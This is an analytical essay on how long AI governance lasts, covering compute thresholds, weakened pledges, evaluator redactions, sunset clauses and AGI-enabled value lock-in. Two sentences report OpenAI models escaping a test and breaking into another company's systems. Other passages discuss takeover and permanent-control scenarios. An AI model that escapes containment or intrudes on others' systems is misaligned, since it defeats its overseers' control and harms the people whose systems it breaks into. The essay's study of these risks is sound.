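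The law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned of the opposite problem, that more models might cross the threshold as computing power grew, bringing more developers under the law. Both problems are possible because cheaper computing pushes models above a fixed threshold, while better training methods let equally capable models stay below it.

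If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, the rate mentioned earlier, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. At that rate, efficiency gains would match the tenfold difference between the European and Californian thresholds in only about 15 months.

California's law may still cover Anthropic. The definition on the California Department of Technology's *transparency in frontier ai act* page includes anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a single frontier model. Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Kaplan's statement doesn't rule out that Anthropic's largest models used more than 10²⁶ operations. But the law's main duties concern frontier models, so a covered company doesn't have to publish the same safety information when it releases a capable model below the threshold. The law wouldn't apply at all to a company whose models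 all stayed below the threshold.

People still disagree about how much compute leading models use. Four days before Kaplan's post, the former White House adviser David Sacks criticised a proposed safety threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he thought the threshold would burden smaller developers and estimated that leading models use roughly 10²⁷ FLOPs, a hundred times more. If many of the best models use less than 10²⁶, the proposed threshold is much closer to them than he suggested.

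### Changing the number or the measure

Legislators can lower a computation threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ by amending one line. Replacing computation with another measure would be harder, because companies have set up systems to record computation and researchers have designed international agreements around monitoring large data centres. backslashN called Kaplan's figures "really bad news" for most of those designs, since a group with fewer chips might train a dangerous model unnoticed. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computation the most dangerous capabilities require.

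California's yearly review could recommend a different measure, but its criteria favour the existing one, computation. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Department of Technology to consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Computation does well on the first two because a developer can estimate it in advance from the size of the model and the amount of data, whereas scores on tests of dangerous abilities exist only after training. Outsiders can also estimate computation roughly from the chips a company has. These criteria are sensible, but they make the state likely to keep using computation even as it becomes a worse guide to danger.

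The alternatives have problems too. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure closely related to perplexity. Kaplan replied that this ignores reinforcement learning. According to Radar Digital, he gave the example of Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, which had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss alone might therefore encourage developers to use more reinforcement learning. Kaplan would instead test what finished models can do and whether they can evade monitoring, and measure how much AI contributes to building its successors. That would probably track danger better, but it is much harder to write into law than a single number.

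A rough calculation shows that the choice of what to measure could last much longer than the choice of number. Suppose legislators change the number every four years on average, while the decision to count computation fades at 1.4% a year, like the early effect in the close-votes study. At a 5% yearly rate of lock-in, the number has a 17% chance of lasting until lock-in, and the measure has a 78% chance. The 78% is probably too high, because Washington and Brussels both chose computation in the autumn of 2023. If either had chosen something else, the other's example might soon have led it to switch.

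### Rules that moved

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 27 July, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, the National Law Review reported that month. The technical standards that companies were supposed to follow weren't ready in time.

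The delay fits Pierson's account. No regulator was enforcing the high-risk duties yet, and many companies hadn't finished preparing for them, so few people had much to lose from a postponement. The duties tied to the 10²⁵ threshold had already applied for almost a year, and they stayed in place. A rule may be easiest to weaken just before it takes effect, when companies are about to bear its costs but few people depend on it.

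Some binding orders disappear even faster. In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic said it would disable both for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). Less than three weeks later, the government was lifting the controls (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*).

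A company can change its own safety framework without outside approval. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 to set out which dangerous abilities it would test for and what safeguards those abilities would require. In April 2025 it added a clause that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm that the risks had changed before relaxing any requirements, and to announce it if it did. The same revision removed persuasion from the abilities the framework tracks.

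In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped that unconditional commitment in February 2026, partly because its competitors had made no such promise. Competition can evidently lead a company to abandon a pledge.

### Laws, pledges and contracts compared

| Rule | Kind | What happened | Time from start to change |
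|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on two Claude models | Government order | The government lifted them | Under 3 weeks |
| Biden's reporting rule at 10²⁶ | Executive order | President Trump revoked it | 15 months |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Pledge | OpenAI loosened it | 16 months |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Statute | Legislators postponed them | 24 months |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Pledge | Anthropic dropped it | 29 months |
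| Limits on Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology | Contract | Both companies rewrote them | 6 years |
| California's SB 53 | Statute | Still in force | 14 months so far |

OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft excluded artificial general intelligence from Microsoft's licence and let OpenAI's board decide when the company had built it. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel would have to confirm any announcement by OpenAI that it had done so, and that Microsoft would keep rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 whether or not the panel confirmed one.

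These cases are too few and too recent to estimate a fading rate for each kind of rule. They suggest that whether a rule lasts depends less on its legal status than on how many people must agree to change it. One president could revoke the order and one company could drop its pledge, but changing the contract required both parties' consent, and changing a statute requires a majority of legislators. The changes also differ in size, since the European amendment moved some dates, while revoking the American order removed the whole reporting duty.

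A statute can also make a pledge harder to weaken quietly. SB 53 lets a large developer write its own safety framework, but the developer must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of making a material change. This gives critics a date and a text to respond to, though it doesn't prevent retreats like those in the table.

Rules can also become stricter. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California for a tougher version of SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). One explanation, from Pierson's theory, is that a company that already complies with a law has less to lose from it and may want its rivals bound too. But OpenAI's models had just escaped a test and broken into another company's systems, and that alone may explain the request. In June, Anthropic had asked for governments to have the power to block risky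 models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*).

In November, Newsom's office announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, argues that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. If so, officials who choose the format of an incident report may also be setting it for other governments.

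### Who controls OpenAI

Decisions about a company's structure can outlast any of its models. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns and gave anything above the cap to the non-profit. The cap for the earliest investors was 100 times their investment. In late 2024 OpenAI planned to end the non-profit's control, but it abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

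OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025 and removed the caps on profit. The subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, which has to balance profit against a stated public purpose. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors.

If an early investor's $10 million stake had grown to $3 billion, the investor would have kept $1 billion under the cap and the non-profit would have received the other $2 billion. Now the investor keeps it all, and the Foundation depends on the value of the shares it holds. This change is probably permanent, because restoring the cap would mean buying out shareholders or persuading them to give up part of what they own. OpenAI's own preferences may not have mattered much, though, since investors had made some of their money conditional on a restructuring.

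The OpenAI Foundation's control over the corporation is easier to lose gradually than all at once. The two boards have largely the same members, who therefore supervise themselves. The attorneys general obtained some protections: the Foundation's safety committee can halt a release, the corporation's directors must put the mission first on safety questions, and OpenAI must give notice of major changes to its governance. These protections will last only if future attorneys general care enough to enforce them.

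### Who can narrow an evaluator's access

Companies have also begun giving outside evaluators access to their internal work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* described a plan to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

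The wording of a redaction clause can determine how much the public learns. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions, and it had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Without that right, readers could not have known how much of the evidence was missing.

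Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. But a bank can't dismiss its examiner, because the examiner's authority comes from law. An AI company grants access voluntarily, so it can choose another evaluator, agree to a smaller scope next time, or let the arrangement end. An evaluator's main protection is that it can leave and explain why in public, which would embarrass the company. These agreements may still have a lasting effect if legislators copy clauses from them into law, including clauses that two legal teams settled in an afternoon.

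### Review and expiry clauses

A review clause requires someone to reconsider a rule on a fixed date, but the rule continues if nobody acts. California's first report on its definitions is due by 1 January 2027, and further reports are due every year after that, with no end date, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. This should help prevent inattention, but it does much less to counter interest groups, because the legislature can ignore the report.

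An expiry clause, or sunset clause, ends a rule unless legislators renew it. The US Congress put one in the 1978 law that created independent prosecutors to investigate senior officials. After investigations of presidents from both parties, few members still wanted the system, and Congress let it lapse in 1999. But the 1994 ban on many semi-automatic weapons also expired under a sunset clause, in 2004, and its supporters have failed to restore it since.

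Suppose that when laws continue by default, legislators repeal 10% of bad laws and 5% of good ones every five years. If laws instead expired every five years unless renewed, suppose 60% of the bad ones and 25% of the good ones would lapse each time.

| | Bad laws left after 20 years | Good laws left after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Laws continue by default | 66% | 81% |
| Laws expire unless renewed | 3% | 32% |

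If a good law does as much good as a bad one does harm, the expiry clause gives a better result in year 20 only if the law has less than about a 56% chance of being good. Legislators writing about a technology that changes every few months have reason to doubt their drafts, which favours expiry. But each renewal gives companies another chance to lobby, so rules that cost powerful companies money may lapse more often than the table assumes, even if the rules are good.

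Legislators can make some parts of a law expire sooner than others. For example, they could let a threshold expire after three years but keep the duty to report, with an agency setting a new threshold if they fail to agree on one. Under the AI Act, the Commission's power to change the 10²⁵ threshold lasts five years and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the member states object. If they did object, the threshold would stay the same, and changing it would again require new legislation.

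## Events that could make an outcome permanent

A law that expires after three years can have permanent effects if an event locks in its requirements before then. Suppose such a law requires a judge to approve every arrest that an AI system recommends. In the second year, the government builds its current rules into AI systems that run all its policing and that nobody can later change. The requirement for a judge's approval then lasts indefinitely, although legislators expected it to last only three years.

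*Persistent Path-Dependence*, by MacAskill at Forethought, gives an example on a larger scale. The framers of the American constitution helped some liberal values survive for about 250 years. If the United States is first to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and AI systems then enforce institutions based on those values, the framers will have influenced the very distant future, even though they had no way to protect anything for that long themselves.

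### What lock-in means

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines lock-in as a large drop in uncertainty about some feature of the long-run future, so that far fewer possibilities for it have more than a trivial probability. This is much more demanding than Arthur's use of the word for a technology that has captured a market.

In his book *The Precipice*, Ord had instead defined lock-in as key aspects of the future becoming almost impossible to change. That definition leaves unclear who would find it impossible. If a dictator could abolish a law at any time but is certain never to want to, the law is locked in under the newer definition because its future is predictable. Finnveden and colleagues admit that their definition also has a drawback, since it treats a ruler who rashly makes his first ideas permanent the same as a society that has thought for centuries and is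 unlikely to change its mind.

They are most concerned with what they call global value lock-in, in which everyone with power holds values from a much smaller range than before and is very unlikely to adopt any others for at least millions of years.

### How AI could preserve an institution

Their argument assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They claim AGI would make extremely long-lasting institutions technically feasible, but say much less about whether anyone would build one.

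Suppose an alliance that dominates the world wants to ban biological weapons for a million years. It has to record exactly what it wants, but a written treaty leaves gaps. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a moral problem that modern technology created. The alliance could instead train an AI system that discusses thousands of borderline cases with the founders, and then store it.

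Computers can store data almost perfectly by keeping several copies and using the value that most of them share. If each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%. Regular checks can repair damaged copies before errors build up. The alliance can also spread the copies around the world, so that a fire or an earthquake destroys only a few. An asteroid or a supervolcano would threaten civilisation mainly by blocking sunlight with dust for a few years, but a well-prepared AI civilisation could use other sources of energy.

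The alliance also needs inspectors and soldiers. People in these jobs have aims of their own, so the alliance would use AI systems that share its goal. Finnveden and colleagues think aligning these systems is easier than the usual problem of aligning AI with human aims. The systems only need to be about as capable as people, and a dominant alliance can test them for as long as it likes because it can stop anyone else from using less careful designs.

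The inspectors have to keep learning about new biology, which might gradually change what they want. To guard against that, the alliance can restart the original system, explain the new situation and ask for its judgement. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton. The alliance can also give several fresh copies the facts in different orders and, if they disagree, choose a safe option even if it isn't the best one. If it feared change enough, it could ban any research that keeps causing disagreement, including philosophy.

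Finally, the alliance must be safe from overthrow by outsiders. Because it controls most of the world's resources, it can build loyal AI systems in far greater numbers than its opponents can. These systems could watch everyone closely enough to stop them from building highly destructive weapons, forming a rival power, or leaving to settle space. Finnveden and colleagues see a more advanced alien civilisation as the main exception.

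### The most doubtful assumptions

| Assumption | How well supported |
|---|---|
| Somebody builds AGI | Taken as given |
| Computers can preserve a complex goal | Strongly, because error correction already works |
| AI systems can share the institution's goal | Less certain, because nobody yet knows how to ensure it |
| They keep the goal as they learn | Less certain, because unknown causes of change may exist |
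| One institution becomes dominant | Taken as given for the strongest version of the argument |
| A dominant institution can hold off rivals | Well, apart from aliens |
| The people in charge want permanence | Discussed only briefly |

The ratings in the table largely follow those of Finnveden and colleagues. They know of no convincing argument that perfectly stable goals are impossible, but say they can't identify and exclude every way a goal might change. They are most confident about stability lasting millions of years on Earth, because an institution could avoid all new situations by halting progress entirely. They think there is at least a 20% chance that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

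Voting among many copies corrects errors that occur separately in different copies, but it doesn't remove the doubt about goals. If the original system misunderstood the founders, every copy shares the misunderstanding and votes the same way. The argument is also weak on dominance, because it shows how an institution could keep overwhelming power but not how it could gain that power.

### Death, design and distance

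MacAskill describes several other developments that could preserve values. Death has always limited how long a ruler can hold power. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s copying his mind into a computer, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the army, the police and the Politburo with copies. Without outside interference, that regime could last indefinitely.

People may also be able to choose the preferences of the beings that come after them. A dictator could then have subjects who sincerely support him, so he would not need to spy on them. Even without a dictator, if moral progress depends on new generations seeing things afresh, it could stop once each generation designs the next to share its views. Individuals might also make their own values permanent. For example, a religious believer might make his own faith unshakable.

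Other developments would remove causes of change. New inventions would stop upsetting the balance of power if people had discovered nearly everything. A world government would have no foreign competitors. Two rival countries could also build a treaty into the AI systems that run their armies, if each could check the other's systems.

If territory became far easier to defend than to attack, whoever held it first could keep it. MacAskill thinks this may be true of other star systems. If so, an official who decided whether to auction star systems or give them to the first arrivals could affect who held power for the rest of history, even if the official was only trying to prevent disputes.

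### Using short-term power to gain more time

A group doesn't need permanent control at the start if it can use a few years in power to secure more years. This is the "lock-in escape velocity" introduced earlier. Finnveden and colleagues argue that such a gradual process would be easier to begin because the group can spread the effort over decades, wait for technology that doesn't exist yet, and start without knowing which values it will eventually preserve.

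A government might make its rule permanent without intending to. Suppose AI speeds up research so much that new weapons appear every few months. A government that only wants to survive the decade might install widespread surveillance and inspect every important AI system. Once it has done this, staying in power for another century might take little more.

A government could pass the point of no return before anyone has the technology for permanent control, if each period in power helps it secure a longer one. MacAskill calls this escape velocity and thinks it is probably already possible. If he is right, a routine decision may not need to last as long as AGI forecasts suggest to affect the permanent outcome. But no regime in history has shown that this process can continue indefinitely, and a government that secures ten years may fail to secure the next twenty.

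### The estimate of one third

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, and he expects most of that fall to come from events other than human extinction or AI taking power from people. He presents this as his own view and doesn't derive it from a model.

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, the mean is 50 and the variance is 2,500. A fall of a third leaves about 1,667 on average. Two quite different centuries would fit that figure:

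- There is a one-in-three chance that events settle the outcome completely, and otherwise the odds stay even.
- Events are certain to tilt the odds, from 50–50 to about 79–21 in one direction or the other, but settle nothing.

On the first reading, MacAskill's estimate of a one-in-three chance of lock-in within 75 years is equivalent to about 0.54% a year. The 5% yearly rate assumed earlier implies a 98% chance over the same period. At the lower rate, the effect of a routine decision has only a 5% chance of lasting until lock-in if it fades at 10% a year, compared with 33% before. If it fades at 1% a year, the chance falls from 83% to 35%. The earlier results therefore depend on lock-in being much more likely than MacAskill thinks, at least if lock-in has to settle everything at once.

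### Why the future might stay open

History gives good reason to doubt any claim of permanence. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. MacAskill replies that past change doesn't have to continue, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably and then settles in a slot. Past rulers were limited by their own deaths, by supporters who could desert them, and by foreign armies. He thinks technology could remove all of these limits.

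Removing only some of the dangers to a regime would achieve little. Suppose a ruler faces a 4% yearly chance of dying, a 3% chance of a coup and a 3% chance of invasion. On average, the ruler lasts ten years. Without the risk of death, the average rises to about 17 years. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which similarly found that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. For a regime to last a million years on average, the combined yearly chance that any remaining danger ends it, including dangers nobody has thought of, must be less than about one in a million.

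People are far from that level of control over AI today. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, and hundreds of test agents took part, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). But Finnveden and colleagues think a larger failure of control would more likely leave AI systems with the wrong goals ruling the world than leave the future undecided, and that outcome could also be permanent. The lack of control is therefore a stronger objection to the idea that a particular human decision would last than to the idea that some outcome would become permanent.

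Power might also stay divided. MacAskill expects that if AI makes research accelerate, even a small lead could grow until one country or alliance dominates. Today's developers are only a few months apart, so the leader could change several times before that happens. If none ever dominates, separate countries could still preserve their own institutions, but they would continue to compete, and competition has historically been one of the main causes of change.

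### When such AI might arrive

MacAskill relied on Metaculus forecasts that gave AGI a 77% chance of arriving by 2045. Some developers expect powerful AI much sooner. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that powerful AI was likely if capabilities kept growing with computing power for another year or two. Because of his job, he knows more than most people about what is coming, but he also has a commercial interest in short forecasts.

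Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests, underestimated it most, along with the general public. Experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public when AGI would arrive, and their dates may also be too late. But Todd's result is weaker evidence about AGI than about recent progress, because AI could take years longer to master a few difficult tasks than the rest.

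Forecasters also change their minds quickly. According to *a visualization of changing agi timelines*, the AI Futures researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their AGI forecasts later during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026.

The date of lock-in matters a great deal for moderately durable effects. An effect that fades at a rate of 10% a year has an 82% chance of lasting two years, but only a 9% chance of lasting until 2050. At 1% a year, the chances are 98% and 79%. Lock-in wouldn't become possible as soon as AGI arrives, since Finnveden and colleagues allow extra time to develop AI that is stable enough. But it could also become possible before AGI, because a government might automate its army and police before AI can do every office job.

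### Handing over decisions one at a time

AI systems could gain permanent control without any single event that establishes it. An office might first let AI draft its decisions, then let it decide simple cases, and later have staff look only at complaints. Each step could save money and reduce mistakes, and the people who approve it would have no reason to consider it historic.

Suppose a benefits agency employs 1,000 officials and each year hands a tenth of the remaining human work to AI. The first step replaces 100 officials, and the agency could undo it by calling them back. After ten years, about 350 officials are left. Although no later step was larger than the first, to undo all ten the agency would have to hire and train about 650 people, and many of those who could have taught them would have retired.

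This is still ordinary persistence, like the continued use of an old keyboard layout. It comes closer to lock-in when the AI systems also do the work needed to reverse the arrangement, such as running the budget or enforcing court orders. Finnveden and colleagues point out that many governments fell because soldiers or officials joined a rebellion or let one succeed. A government that automates those jobs no longer depends on their consent. It then matters much more whether its AI systems obey any order or only lawful ones, and they may have inherited that rule from a much simpler product.

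AI companies have already handed over much of their work to AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's codebase in September. Staff who no longer write code may find it harder to judge the result, even if they still decide what to build. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within five to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. They could lose control in this way even if the law still put them in charge.

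### The dispute of November 2026

How much decision-making power people should give to AI became a public argument in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) cited unnamed sources in reporting for the news site Axios that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should give some of this power to superintelligent AI. According to the report, they reasoned that once self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, insisting on human drivers leads to more deaths, and that the same would be true of curing diseases or preventing disasters.

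Mills also cited past remarks by Amodei, who said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Amodei also said that people should stay in charge in many other cases, even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

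Critics replied that giving up some decisions would lead to giving up all of them. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, opposed a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future, though neither named Anthropic.

Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI a terrible idea, but distinguished this from letting AI complete a task such as designing a cancer drug. His view of such tasks was "mixed". He thought some deployments might have to slow down to give workers time to adapt, and that using AI too autonomously to build its successors might need limits. Mills reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free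 will* that Amodei complained that rivals repeated slogans about human control without changing their products. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him about the slogans. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

Some critics outside the companies were still unconvinced. Williams (2026) argued in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that Amodei's writing supports the original interpretation and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. Lovely (2026) objected in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that nobody had voted for companies to build machines that replace people, so democratic control afterwards would come too late.

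Other people expect a handover without wanting one. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI laboratory who did not prefer rule by AI but saw no alternative once superintelligence existed. Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handing over control, but this is only one writer's figure. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) gives the personal opinion of OpenAI's Dean Ball, who wants people to keep control of their institutions. In the lecture on which he based the essay, Ball said that many in the industry intuitively expect AI to take over, whether or not they think that would be good. He rejected this view, arguing that people who held it would have expected far more unemployment and loss of human control by now. But he accepted that he could be wrong, especially if companies run entirely by AI began to outcompete those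 run by people.

The AI company heads in this dispute all have a commercial interest in it, and their stated positions are close. Altman, like Amodei, has called a handover of society's future a "terrible idea". It is harder to say where a task ends and governing begins. Approving one benefits claim is a task, but an AI system that decides every claim, sets the order of inspections and drafts the next year's budget does much of what a government does. If the agency in the earlier example kept 50 trained officials to decide a random sample of claims by hand, it would still have people who could judge the system's decisions and train their successors, but a manager looking for savings might easily cut those jobs first.

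## Whether the direction of a lasting effect can be known

A choice could affect a country for centuries without anyone being able to tell whether the effect is good or bad. For example, keeping 50 trained officials to check an AI system's decisions could guard against mistakes, but it might also reassure the public so much that the agency hands over decisions it would otherwise have kept.

In 2000, the philosopher James Lenman argued that nearly every act raises this problem. In his example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman, who turns out to be a distant ancestor of Hitler. Even an act as small as delaying a couple by a few minutes can change which child they conceive, and that child's life then affects when other people meet. Lenman concluded that people can't guide their choices by total consequences, because they can foresee only a tiny part of them.

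### Simple and complex cluelessness

Greaves replied in 2016 that people can often ignore such effects. Suppose an AI company must decide whether to release a minor update on Tuesday or Wednesday. The update will keep some users up late, so the choice of day changes which children they have, and one of those children might become a tyrant. But for every story in which a Tuesday release leads to a tyrant, there is an equally plausible one in which a Wednesday release does. Greaves calls this kind of uncertainty "simple cluelessness". The company can treat the unknown effects as balanced and choose the day that suits its engineers.

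MacAskill takes a similar view in a remark that DiGiovanni (2026) quotes in *Cluelessness*. He thinks the chance of doing harm by changing who is born and the chance of doing more good than expected cancel out. Thorstad adds that an act can change who lives in the future without much changing how good the future is.

Suppose the company has found a way to make models follow instructions more reliably, and has to decide whether to publish it. Other developers could use the method to prevent accidents. But reliable models are easier to sell, so publication might also attract money that speeds up the race between developers. Publication would also give more power to whoever writes the instructions. Greaves calls a case like this complex cluelessness, because there are strong reasons on both sides and no clear way to compare them. The company can't assume the good and bad effects cancel out,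 since it has evidence about them and no reason to think the two sides are exactly equal.

If releasing the update on Wednesday saved an engineer an hour of work, that would be enough reason to choose Wednesday, but saving an hour wouldn't settle whether to publish the method. Most decisions about data filters, refusal defaults and legal thresholds are like the decision about publishing, because people can give serious reasons why each might help or do harm in the long run.

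### Weak evidence and noisy forecasts

Thorstad argues that an act's good and bad long-run effects largely cancel out in expectation, even if they don't balance exactly. Someone who knows nothing about an act's long-run value should think good and bad effects equally likely. Evidence about the distant future is usually weak, so it should change their view only a little. For instance, Rome's sacking of Carthage had a major effect on history, but it is still hard to say whether that effect was good or bad.

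He gives several reasons to distrust long-run forecasts. Researchers have checked only a few sets of forecasts made 20 or 30 years ahead, with mixed results. He knows of no such checks for forecasts centuries ahead outside narrow scientific fields, and most experts decline to forecast that far. The value of the future also depends on many things. A charity may be able to predict how many malaria deaths its bed nets will prevent, but the nets also affect population, economic growth and public services.

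In a footnote, Thorstad adapts a formula from the economists Gabaix and Laibson to show how far a forecast should change someone's mind. Let U be the true long-run value of an act. Before seeing a forecast, the person's uncertainty about U follows a bell curve centred on zero, with variance σ²U. The forecast equals U plus a random error with variance σ²ε. The person's best estimate is then the forecast multiplied by

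D = 1 / (1 + σ²ε / σ²U)

Suppose long-run effects are typically about 10 units of good or harm, so σU is 10, and a forecast for some AI policy is +20. The table shows what to conclude from this forecast for different sizes of forecasting error.

| Typical error (σε) | D | Revised estimate | Chance that the effect is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | +10 | 92% |
| 30 | 0.1 | +2 | 58% |
| 100 | 0.01 | +0.2 | 51% |

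Noise shrinks the estimate but never reverses its sign, so a noisy forecast still gives some indication of direction. Whether that matters depends on how large the possible effects are. If possible effects and forecasting errors were both a thousand times larger, D would stay the same, and in the middle row a forecast of +20,000 would still leave an estimate of +2,000. Weak evidence alone therefore doesn't make the long run unimportant. To conclude that it is unimportant, Thorstad also needs very large effects to be improbable, which he tries to show with his argument from rapid diminution. He also accepts that complete symmetry between good and bad may not describe complex cluelessness.

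In Webb's related model, even an effect that lasts forever has a finite expected value if forecasts get noisier fast enough with distance.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the speed matters. Suppose a forecaster predicts a benefit of one unit a year forever, and D falls to one half by year 20. If the error variance grows with the square of time, D in year t is 1/(1 + (t/20)²), and all future years together count for about 31 units. If the variance grows in proportion to time, D is 1/(1 + t/20), and the total has no upper limit but grows slowly, reaching 79 units after a thousand years and 216 after a million.

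Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* estimated Webb's model from real forecasts. Noise grew fairly gradually and roughly linearly over 20 years, though the data could not reliably show a curve. This is mildly encouraging for forecasts a decade or two ahead, but a curve too slight to notice over 20 years could make a very large difference over a thousand.

### Schwitzgebel's billion-year horizon

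In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, Schwitzgebel argues that nobody can justifiably expect an act to have more than a negligible good influence a billion or more years from now. He gives three arguments:

- If there is any chance that an act has infinitely many good and bad effects, its total expected value is undefined. A donation to charity would then be no better than burning down a neighbour's house.
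- People can invent equally plausible stories in which the same event is good or bad for the very distant future.
- Hardly any effect would last that long anyway. With only a 1% chance of disappearing every million years, an effect has a 0.004% chance of lasting a billion.

The argument from infinity is a problem for anyone who counts all future consequences equally, whatever they are deciding. Ignoring consequences after a cut-off date would avoid this problem, but Schwitzgebel points out that the date needs a justification, and that ignorance might justify a much earlier date.

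In one of his stories, which he offers as an illustration and not a recommendation, a nuclear war has a 5% chance of killing everyone, but any survivors learn enough caution to cut the risk of extinction from 2% to 1.9% per century for 10,000 years. Humanity's chance of surviving that period then rises from 13.3% to 14.0%.

Schwitzgebel's story is easier to assess than he suggests. On his figures, the survivors would have to remember the lesson for about 5,000 years before their extra caution made up for the initial 5% risk. If they forgot it after 1,000 years, the chance of survival would fall to 12.7%. Few lessons last 5,000 years, which is good reason to doubt the story. People can sometimes test a claim about the distant future by asking how long each step has to last.

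### Possibilities nobody has thought of

DiGiovanni is more concerned with what people leave out of their forecasts. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the distant future. That person might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, and would probably never have thought of hastening the scientific revolution. People making decisions about AI may be missing something equally important.

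DiGiovanni sets out his argument in three premises:

- To prefer one act to another because of its total consequences, a person needs some reason to think that an ideal reasoner with the same evidence would give it a higher expected value.
- If the person's understanding of the consequences is vague enough, they have no such reason for either act.
- Everyone's understanding of the consequences for the whole future is that vague.

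If all three are true, nobody can justify preferring any act to another by its total consequences.

DiGiovanni argues against assuming, as the company did when it chose a release day, that the unknown possibilities are balanced. People do have evidence about them, because each new consideration someone discovers is a clue to what else they have missed. Suppose a campaigner for AI welfare realises that public sympathy could help a dangerous AI gain power. More unpleasant surprises may follow, or this may be the only one. People also tend to discover considerations that interest them or that their friends discuss, so the ones they know about are probably a biased sample. DiGiovanni sees no reliable way to tell the overall direction of the bias.

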